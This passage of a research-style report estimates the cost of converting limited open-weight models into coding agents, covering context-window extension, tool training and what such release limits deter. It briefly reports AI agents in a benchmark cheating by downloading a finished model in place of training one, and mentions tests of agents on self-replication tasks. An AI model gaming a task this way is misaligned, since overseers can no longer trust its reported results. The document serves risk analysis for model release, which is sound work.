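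Thousands of well-formed calls alone produced no measurable improvement, and the useful part of the examples was the text explaining why each call came next. This conclusion calls for some caution because the version without reasoning was trained only once, and Qwen 3 may already have tended to reason before acting, a tendency that the examples without reasoning suppressed. Still, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance when repeated runs typically differ by one or two points.

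Format still matters after a model has learned to use tools, because a skill learned by imitation seems to be partly tied to the format of the examples. SERA's training examples all used the tools of one scaffold, SWE-agent, and Shen and colleagues found that even subtle differences in formatting made the model much worse. To connect it to Claude Code, whose tools have other names, they had to write a program that translates between the two, matching even the whitespace and the layout of directory listings. Without a close match, the model could get stuck rechecking an edit it had already made correctly. Even with the translation, it sometimes tries to call a "submit" tool that Claude Code doesn't have. These problems are a nuisance for the person deploying the model but not a great barrier.

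### How SERA makes its examples

Earlier projects mostly made training tasks by inserting a bug into a working program, running its tests to confirm that something broke, and running them again after the repair. This needs a working test environment for every codebase. Shen and colleagues, a small team with 32 GPUs, wanted to avoid that. Their method has a teacher model do each task twice:

1. Pick a random function in a codebase and one of 51 types of bug. Tell the teacher that there is a bug of that type related to the function, whether or not there is one.
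2. Let the teacher explore the code and make a change, for up to 115 steps. Save the trajectory and the patch, P₁.
3. Ask the teacher to write up the change as a pull request, the kind of description a programmer attaches to a proposed edit.
4. Start the teacher afresh with only that description, and let it try to make the same change. Save the second trajectory and patch, P₂.
5. Compare the patches line by line.

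The comparison gives a recall score

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

which is the share of the first patch's lines that reappear in the second. If the first patch changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. No step runs a test, so the method works on any code, including private code that has no tests at all.

The instruction in step 1 is deliberately vague. When the teacher is told about a bug that may not exist, it often tidies up the code or its documentation instead, as programmers do in much of their real work. In about 2% of the first attempts, the teacher judged its own change unrelated to the instruction, and the program then tried another type of bug.

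With up to 7,400 training examples, models trained on exact reproductions (recall r = 1) did no better than models trained on second attempts that shared nothing with the first (r = 0). Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong patch usefully demonstrates how to search a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. They expect correctness to matter more once a model has learned the basics. The difference between the conditions was close to statistically significant (p = 0.066), and each had only three runs, so checking may still have a small benefit.

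### What the money bought

The table shows how the student's score rose with the number of trajectories. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, and the student always worked in a 32K window. The costs include generating the data and training on it, at $2 per hour for each Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Trajectories | Cost, own GPUs | Cost, teacher through an API | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 24.4 |
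| 400 | $75 | $37 | 33.5 |
| 1,500 | $280 | $138 | 38.9 |
| 3,000 | $560 | $275 | 39.7 |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | $679 | 44.0 |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | $1,469 | 46.6 |

The first $75 of spending raised the score by nine points, and after that each doubling of the data added about two and a half. Through the API, a trajectory costs less than four cents to generate and nearly six cents to train on. The teacher model makes about 35 calls per trajectory, and almost 96% of the billed tokens are its earlier history, which it rereads on every call.

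The best model, SERA-32B, was trained on about 25,000 trajectories generated by the stronger GLM-4.6. It solved 49.5% of the benchmark in a 32K window and 54.2% in a 64K window, more than any earlier model whose code and data are public. Shen and colleagues say that beating previous open work takes 40 GPU-days, or $2,000. That is a fair figure for passing the earlier record of 42.2%, but the 49.5% model cost about $4,300 at their rate of 17 cents per trajectory, or closer to $7,000 counting the first attempts from which those trajectories were derived.

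Their figure of $9,000 for matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, is shakier. It comes from a curve fitted to the results:

y = c − a · x^(−b)

Here y is the score, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the ceiling that the score approaches, and a and b are fitted constants. One appendix uses the curve to predict that matching Devstral would cost $7,000 or $15,000, depending on who runs the teacher model, and puts the cost of matching GLM-4.5-Air at $9,000. Another appendix predicts $6,000, $23,000 or $47,000. All of these figures exceed the cost of the largest run in the table. In a 32K window, however, SERA-32B already roughly matched Devstral, scoring 49.5% against 50.0%. In a 64K window, Devstral led by five points.

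SERA's claims to be 26 and 57 times cheaper than earlier methods compare the cost of reaching the same score. SkyRL-Agent, a reinforcement-learning project, spent $9,202 to reach 39.4%, and SERA's cost curve reaches that score at $352. SWE-smith, which inserts bugs and checks them with tests, spent $3,395 to reach a score in the low thirties, which SERA's curve reaches at $60. The $60 figure is an extrapolation too, because it is below the cost of SERA's smallest run. The SWE-smith comparison also involves different student models, since SWE-smith's result came from the older Qwen 2.5.

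Much of the saving came from the choice of teacher model. SWE-smith had used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods using that teacher, the same student and 4,776 trajectories each, and the student scored 30.0% with SERA and 25.3% with SWE-smith. The SERA method is somewhat better, but its 4,776 Claude examples raised the student's score less than 400 examples from GLM-4.5-Air did. The two teachers score about the same on the benchmark, and GLM-4.5-Air is probably the better teacher because it writes longer and more detailed reasoning. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, which makes those models worse teachers than other models with similar scores. Several open-weight models show their reasoning in full.

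### Long tasks need room

A quarter of SERA's best-matched trajectories were longer than 32K tokens. Trajectories that are too long are usually cut off at the end, and how much is cut affects the trained model's score. Among versions trained on 3,000 trajectories, the one whose examples all fit without cutting scored 40.6%, the one whose examples lost only their last few steps scored 43.0%, and the one whose examples were cut at arbitrary points scored 37.5%.

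A 4,096-token window would cut off most of a 32K-token repair. With 35 tool calls in those 32K tokens, each call takes up about 940 tokens, so the model would see only the first four. It might learn how a repair begins, but an outsider would have to extend the window before teaching it to complete one.

Running an agent in a longer window also raises its score, at least if the scaffold keeps the whole history. These are percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved:

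| Model | 32K window | 64K | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 49.5 | 54.2 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5 | 57.4 | – |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 50.0 | 59.1 | 68.0 (256K) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.3 | 39.7 | 59.2 (128K) |

Of the first three models, SERA gained the least, and it was the only one whose training stopped at 32K tokens. Shen and colleagues did not measure the scores in the last column themselves, so the scaffolds may differ. To keep the comparison fair, they also ran every model without compaction, which would probably narrow these gaps. This is still about the most direct evidence available that a short window hurts an otherwise identical agent, but it only covers windows of 32K tokens and above, and the design in question has a 4K window.

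### The teacher as a ceiling

Shen and colleagues note that a student model trained by imitation is largely limited to what its teacher can do. They expect that frontier developers, who have no stronger teacher to copy, may need reinforcement learning to make progress.

In their own data, the teacher's ability limited the student mainly when the teacher was the weaker one. GLM-4.5-Air solves 50.5% of tasks in a 32K window, and its best student solved 46.6%. GLM-4.6 solves 60.8%, but with 16,000 examples its student was only half a point better than GLM-4.5-Air's, and with 25,000 it was still 11 points below GLM-4.6. So the number of examples limited that student more than the teacher did.

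Training on a single codebase can bring a student model to its teacher's level. After training on 8,000 trajectories from Django alone, at a cost of about $1,300, the student solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, against 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. The student also scored slightly higher on SymPy, a mathematics library, but six points lower on Sphinx, a documentation tool. Its leads are within the noise, and with a 64K context window the teacher scored higher on all three.

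This limit matters for a model released as a tool rather than an agent. An outsider has reason to convert it only if it reasons better than the available open-weight agents, since otherwise they could use one of those instead. The teacher would then be weaker than the student. Imitation could presumably still teach the student how to search files and recover from errors. These experiments don't test whether it would then use its better reasoning over a long task or perform at roughly the teacher's level, because every student in them was weaker than its teacher.

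### Does reasoning carry over?

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model trained to think about code, rather than act on it, can quickly become an agent. Most of the researchers worked at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model that had been pretrained but not yet taught to chat or follow instructions.

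The team first trained the model for a fixed procedure called Agentless. A program prompts the model to identify the files that contain the bug, then shows it those files and prompts it for an edit. Each answer is a single turn. The team trained the model on about 150 billion tokens of bug reports, patches and related text, then on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, then with reinforcement learning, where the reward was 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. With 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests per problem, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

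They taught the model to work in a loop only after this preparation, using 5,016 public trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the SWE-smith project. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of tasks with one attempt each. For comparison, they trained the base model on the same trajectories without the preparation. In their analysis, that model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts (39%), while the prepared model succeeded in 718 (48%).

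The prepared model also needed only about 100 trajectories to match the best single-attempt score that the base model reached with all 5,016. After training on the full set, it kept making progress beyond 70 turns, while the base model's gains tailed off at around 50. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that skills in locating bugs, editing code and reflecting on one's own mistakes transfer from single answers to long runs.

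This is a problem for the tool-like release. A model that reasons well but has not practiced in agent loops resembles their model just before its last training stage, and 100 trajectories cost almost nothing. It also weakens the comparison between leaving a skill untrained and filtering out a scientific domain, because the model already seems to have most of what tool use needs.

But the model had already seen some tool use, because the 150 billion tokens included simulated sessions in which a model opened, searched and edited files. These sessions came to about 10 billion tokens, and the team trained on them four times, so they made up roughly a quarter of that stage. The preparation also took a lot of compute. Training a model of this size on 150 billion tokens would take something like 140,000 A100 hours, an estimate scaled up from Llama 2 7B's pretraining hours. The released model in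 the scenario would already be able to reason, so an outsider would not have to train it to do so.

### Starting from a raw base model

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, skipped the preparation and got higher scores. Their project, OpenSWE, consists of 45,320 programming tasks drawn from 12,800 public code repositories, and each task has its own working test environment. Language-model agents built the environments on 64 machines in about two weeks. The team had GLM-4.7, another open-weight model, attempt every task four times and kept the successful runs from tasks it solved once or twice, which removed the trivial tasks and the apparently impossible ones. They also discarded any run that used the command "git pull", which could have fetched the finished fix from the internet.

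About 13,000 trajectories remained. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on them without reinforcement learning, using texts of up to 128K tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Base then solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen2.5-72B-Base solved 66.0%. Both scores are well above SERA's, although these models worked in a 128K-token window.

The project cost about $1.47 million, with $891,000 spent on the environments and $576,000 on generating and selecting the trajectories. Generating and selecting cost $44 per trajectory, compared with less than 20 cents for SERA. Much of this spending doesn't have to be repeated, because the environments are now public. Some of it may also have been unnecessary. When the same team trained the same models on tasks from SWE-rebench, an older public collection, the larger one reached 63.4%, only 2.6 points lower than with the project's own data. The smaller one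 reached 50.2%, so the better data made more difference to it.

Agent training did not weaken these models' other abilities, whereas extending a model's context window often does. The 32B model's MMLU score stayed at 83.6%, and its score on competition mathematics problems rose from 58.0% to 66.2%. Some of that gain may have come only from practice at answering questions, which a raw base model lacks.

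OpenSWE is the best evidence that missing tool training is not much of an obstacle by itself. Qwen2.5's base models had not been trained to chat or call tools, though their pretraining text may well have included examples of tool use. Yang and colleagues note that base models often fail to use tools or get stuck in loops when used as agents. Training the Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 good examples was enough to fix these problems.

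### Learning from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so it isn't limited by the ability of a teacher model. Zhang and colleagues recently trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection. Each run had 80 steps, and at each step the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 10,240 attempts. A run took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours, which is one to two days on a machine with eight AMD MI355X GPUs. At SERA's price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $340 to $800.

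The method, GRPO, compares the attempts at one task with each other. If R_i is the reward for attempt i, the model learns from the difference

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_8) / 8

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets 0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the task teaches nothing. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

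1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

which is 99% at p = 0.5 and 8% at p = 0.01. A model that almost never finishes a task would waste nearly all of its practice, so an outsider would have to begin with imitation. That is one way in which withholding the skill does raise the price, since it rules out starting with the method that needs no teacher.

Qwen3.5-9B did not have this problem. Before any of this training, it solved 57.2% of the 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the final test, more than SERA-32B solves after all its training, though Qwen3.5-9B had a 128K context window. The percentages below are averages over three runs.

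| Tasks used for training | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| SWE-Gym, original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| SWE-Gym, audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on SWE-Gym's original tasks raised the model's score by three points on one benchmark and not at all on a newer one. The problem was the tests that decide the reward. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine about 2,000 of the tasks and found that 55% had a faulty test, counting a test as faulty only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix when run. In one task, the issue report called for a warning without giving the wording, but the hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence, so the model was rewarded for guessing it. Also, about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

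With the faulty tasks repaired or removed, the average gain over the model before this training was 3.9 points across the two benchmarks. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, and its results are public. The training used a few hundred dollars of GPU time and slightly improved an agent that its developer had already trained.

### What the starting models already had

| Project | Starting model | Earlier tool training | Longest text in the project's training | SWE-bench Verified, before and after (%) |
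|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA | Qwen 3-32B | Yes | 32K | 24.4 → 49.5 |
| Kimi-Dev | Qwen2.5-72B-Base | None, until the project added simulated sessions | 64K | – → 48.6 |
| OpenSWE | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | None known | 128K | – → 62.4 |
| SWE-Gym study | Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 128K | 57.2 → 62.6 |

The cheapest results come from starting models that can already call tools. Shen and colleagues chose Qwen 3 over its predecessor because it was better at calling tools, and they note that a model can't work as a coding agent unless it can produce valid tool calls. SERA's first nine points cost $75, and the same money would probably buy a smaller gain with a model never trained to use tools. How much smaller is unknown, because Shen and colleagues tried no other family of starting model.

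No project in the table had to work around a short context window. Qwen 3's native window is 32K tokens, and the others trained without trouble on texts of 64K or 128K. Of the work described here, only ToolLLM both lengthened a model's window and gave the model its first tool training. It did so in 2023, with a 7-billion-parameter model and much easier tasks.

Extending the window and training on trajectories might interfere with each other, since a model with a cheaply extended window could misread its training trajectories. They might also help each other. A trajectory is a long text in which the next action often depends on something many pages back, and practice with such distant dependencies separates good extensions from cheap ones. Fu and colleagues' 13,000 trajectories, at up to 128K tokens each, could amount to more than a billion tokens in five passes, which is within the range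 used for the smaller window extensions. Nobody seems to have tried this training on a model with a native window of 4,096 tokens, so there is no measured price for converting a model that lacks both a long window and tool training.

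## What the limits add to the cost of conversion, and whom that stops

Nobody has published the price of a whole conversion, but the published prices of its parts add up to several thousand dollars of GPU time. That would deter a student who just wants to try out an agent, but it would hardly matter to a company or an organised criminal group. If one of them puts the converted model online, others can use it without paying for the conversion.

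### Adding up one conversion

SERA prices GPU time at $2 an hour. At that rate, the 384 GPU-hours that YaRN used to extend Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to 128K cost $768, and SERA's 40 GPU-days of agent training cost $1,920. The total is about $2,700. Making up for missing tool-call tokens and structured output adds almost nothing, because free software can replace them.

YaRN's model had 7 billion parameters, though, and SERA's had 32 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of a dense model, so the same extension of a 32B model would take about 1,760 hours. The hourly rate may also be too low. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, although an H100 is faster than the A100s in the YaRN run.

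| Item | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window to 128K, 7B model (published run) | 384 | $770 | $1,150 |
| Window to 128K, 32B model (scaled up) | 1,760 | $3,500 | $5,300 |
| Agent training, 32B model (SERA) | 960 | $1,900 | $2,900 |
| Both, 32B model | 2,720 | $5,400 | $8,200 |

For a 32B model, the longer context window costs more than the agent training. An outsider who needs only 32K tokens would pay about half as much for the window by using LongLoRA. The agent-training figure is probably too low for a model with no tool training, because SERA's starting model could already call tools. SERA's best version cost up to $7,000.

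The table leaves out the cost of the hardware that runs the finished agent. One H100 running around the clock at $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month, so after four months the hardware would have cost more than the conversion. But anyone who runs an open-weight agent of that size has this expense, whether or not its developer released it with limits.

### Skill and failed runs

The figures in the table also hold only if someone knows what to do and gets it right the first time. Rank and colleagues gave AI agents a similar job, which provides some evidence on both points. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a benchmark on which to improve its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100, which costs up to $30. It received no starter code or training data.

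In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3 4B to write small programs. Its first training attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and traced a loading failure to a missing configuration file. After 104 turns and $4.62 in API fees, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The failed attempt took more than half of the GPU time. A team that wasted compute at the same rate would pay more than double the figures in the table.

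The agents were good at teaching the format of a tool call. The four base models averaged 1.5% on a function-calling test, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised that to 75.9%. The developers' own trained versions averaged 85.0%. The best result for Gemma 3 4B was 89%, while Google's chat version scored 67%. But each question on the test needs only a single call. Results also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 40.8 for GPT-5.2.

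Across all seven benchmarks, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. A base model with a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training averaged 18.1%. So an outsider without expertise can probably get the format for very little money, while broader skills still take people who know how to train models. The need for such people may not last, because the best score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% in early 2026.

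Some agents cheated by downloading the developer's finished chat model instead of training their own. An outsider would gladly do the same, but can't if the developer never released a version with tool training.

### What a cheap enhancement can buy

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at the general pattern. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, called post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five kinds:

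- Tools, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser.
- Prompting, such as asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding, including the programs that turn a model into an agent.
- Solution choice, in which the system generates many answers and picks one.
- Data, meaning more or better examples for fine-tuning.

Davidson and colleagues compare enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain, C′/C. C is the amount of computation used to train a model before the enhancement is added. C′ is the estimated amount of training computation a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well as the enhanced one.

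Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and Toolformer's about 1.5 × 10²², so on those questions the tools helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of its original training. Its translations didn't improve noticeably even with the translator, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

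Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One exception used 10%, when Google trained a model further on a large, carefully cleaned set of scientific papers. The YaRN run was more typical, using about 0.2% of Llama 2 7B's pretraining hours.

These percentages count only computation. One enhancement involved training a second model to check each step of a mathematical solution, which took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute. People also had to label 800,000 steps, which at five seconds each is over 1,100 hours of work. Converting a model into an agent can avoid most of this labour because a stronger model writes the examples, but someone still has to set up the scaffolds and judge the results.

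The gains may also be overstated. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they suspect that researchers prefer benchmarks that make their own methods look good. They also found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they redid the estimate with newer models.

This measure mostly cannot be applied to agents, because a bare model cannot run code or browse, and no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require those things. The only agent with a measurable gain was LATS, which searches through many attempts at a programming problem. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a test of small programs, a gain equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, but running it took about 80 times as much computation. A claim that conversion is worth ten times the training compute, or any other fixed multiple, is therefore not defensible.

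### How much depends on the scaffold

In 2023, scaffolds had limited success in getting more out of models, though they looked promising. Davidson and colleagues describe tests in which Kinniment and colleagues, from the organisation now called METR, tried four agent designs on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. One task was to fine-tune LLaMA 7B to increase its context length. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Three years later, agents do comparable fine-tuning jobs on their own in an afternoon, though not always well.

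More recent work suggests that training matters more than the scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested capable models on machine-learning engineering. Adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding-agent loop helped little and often made results worse. The paper hypothesizes that post-training on coding-agent work already teaches a model the skills this structure would supply, such as recovering from a failed step and deciding when a result is good enough.

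If that hypothesis is right, a model released without such training would depend more on its scaffold, and a clever scaffold would be an expensive substitute for the missing skill. This is an inference, since the hypothesis concerns models that had the training. If it holds, the withheld training is a bigger obstacle than the missing interface, as the coding experiments also suggest.

### Whom the limits stop

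A limit can be useful even if it's removable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that content filters and other software shipped with a model guard against accidents and harmful use by unsophisticated people, even though users can trivially disable them. A missing tool template is similar. People who download a model without one and run it in a standard agent program will often get nonsense, and some will give up or choose another model.

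Others will lose time, but the known delays are short: twelve days for Llama 3's overnight extension and a few days for a worked example of function calling with Gemma 3. Converting a 32B model would take about two weeks on an eight-GPU machine, even if nothing went wrong.

The limits could be more effective in combination with other measures. The institute rates filtering the training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques. In its own experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. If a model had both a short context window and filtered training data, anyone who paid the extra cost of converting it would get an agent that knew little about viruses and was therefore less useful for work involving them.

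The developer can also release the model in stages, starting with one it hosts itself. This changes how well the same limits work.

| | Developer hosts the model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Short window | The server rejects longer inputs | Users rescale positions and fine-tune |
| No tool interface | Users can still read actions from plain text, but the developer can scan for them | Users write a template and a parser |
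| No tool training | Users can't fine-tune unless the developer offers it | Users fine-tune on public examples |
| A problem appears later | The developer changes or withdraws the model | Existing copies stay in use |

Users can still work around the limits of a hosted model. A scaffold can compact an agent's history into a 4,096-token window and send the model one short prompt after another. This is slow, because the agent would need a summary after nearly every action, or close to 200 calls for a 100-turn task. Davidson and colleagues mention restricting how often a customer can use a model as one way to stop risky enhancements, and such restrictions would affect this agent much more than a person asking questions. A host can also check who its customers are. But if it sells fine-tuning as a service, it gives customers some ability to remove the limits. Casper and colleagues point out that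 several of the experiments that broke models' safety training used such services.

### The price honest users pay

Honest users also lose long documents and easy tool use, and they are less likely than a determined attacker to spend two weeks and several thousand dollars removing the limits. Until someone publishes a conversion, the limits could therefore hinder honest users more than the attackers they are meant to stop.

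Once someone publishes a converted model, the cost of conversion stops almost nobody. YaRN's code and trained models are public, and the books used for training came from a public collection. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If a $5,400 conversion were downloaded 26,500 times, as the community template for DeepSeek-R1 was, it would cost about 20 cents per download.

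Removing the limits takes so little computation that it is also hard to govern. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, which few organisations can afford, and some governance proposals would monitor large clusters of chips for training runs of that size. Eight GPUs running for two weeks would not attract attention. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating the results of tests for dangerous abilities as a lower bound, since later enhancements may increase those abilities, and acting before a model reaches the level of ability that causes concern.

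Before releasing a model with a short context window, the developer should convert it and test the result, because that is roughly what the most capable outsiders will have. Conversion adds a few thousand dollars, which is small compared with the cost of training. If the converted version is too dangerous to publish, it's hard to see how the short window could make the original safe.

### Designs that might be harder to extend

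A developer could try to design the network so that its context window is more expensive to extend. One old design encodes each position as a row of numbers in a table that the model learns in training. GPT-2's table has 1,024 rows, so the model can't process a 1,025th token.

Unfortunately for such a developer, the table stretches. Karypis, McAuley and Karypis (2023), in *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences*, filled in new rows between the old ones. If the window grows by a whole-number factor β, the new row for position i is

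e′_i = ((β − r) / β) · e_k + (r / β) · e_(k+1)

where k is i/β rounded down and r is the remainder. With β = 4, position 10 gets half of old row 2 and half of old row 3. They then trained the model on short texts made of four separate pieces of a long document, each keeping its original positions, much as PoSE does. The perplexities below are for scientific papers, on which GPT-2 had already had some extra training at its normal length.

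| GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table stretched, no further training | 6.68 (unstretched) | 6.33 | 7.10 |
| Table stretched, then trained on pieces | – | 6.31 | 6.43 |

Even without further training, perplexity rose only slightly at four times the native length, and the stretched tables kept working up to at least five times that length. In a RoPE model of similar size without rescaling, perplexity rose from 6.68 at the native length to 52.6 at four times that length. These tests measured only perplexity, and none covered the 32-fold stretch from 4,096 tokens to 128K, which would require 31 new rows between each pair of old ones. I doubt that would work without substantial training, but that is a guess. An outsider might also remove the table and retrain briefly, as Gelberg and colleagues did with RoPE, though their method has no published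 test on a learned table.

Fixed local attention, in which each layer sees only the latest w tokens, is another candidate. *RATTENTION* (2025) lists Gemma 2 and Mistral as models that use windows such as 4,096 tokens. Information can still travel further by passing from layer to layer. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the theoretical reach after l layers as l × w, or 131,072 tokens for 32 layers and a 4,096-token window. In practice the signal fades, and according to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective reach stays proportional to the window size however many layers there are.

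A model made only of local layers would lose distant facts in a long text even if it otherwise handled the text normally. To handle it normally, the model might first need a small software change that keeps the first few tokens visible, because models tend to put surplus attention on those tokens and their output breaks down without them. To let the model recall distant facts, an outsider would have to widen the layers' attention windows. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this to a model with only local layers. This too is an inference, but it may be no harder than an ordinary extension, because layers that have learned distances up to 4,096 tokens resemble those of any model with a 4,096-token native window.

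Mixed designs look less promising as a safeguard. Trinity, which has some layers that attend to the whole text, extended well. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found that in hybrids of local attention and layers that carry information forward, shorter local windows improved retrieval from texts longer than those used in training. A developer who shortened the local windows to hinder extension might therefore make it easier.

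Small models seem to gain less from conversion. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools, and Trinity's smaller models were harder to extend than its largest. But this evidence is partly from 2023, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, now fixes more than half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Small models are also the cheapest to convert. If cost scales with model size, the YaRN run would cost about $330 for a model with 3 billion parameters. If such a model is safe to release, that is probably because it is weak, in which case its short context window adds little protection.
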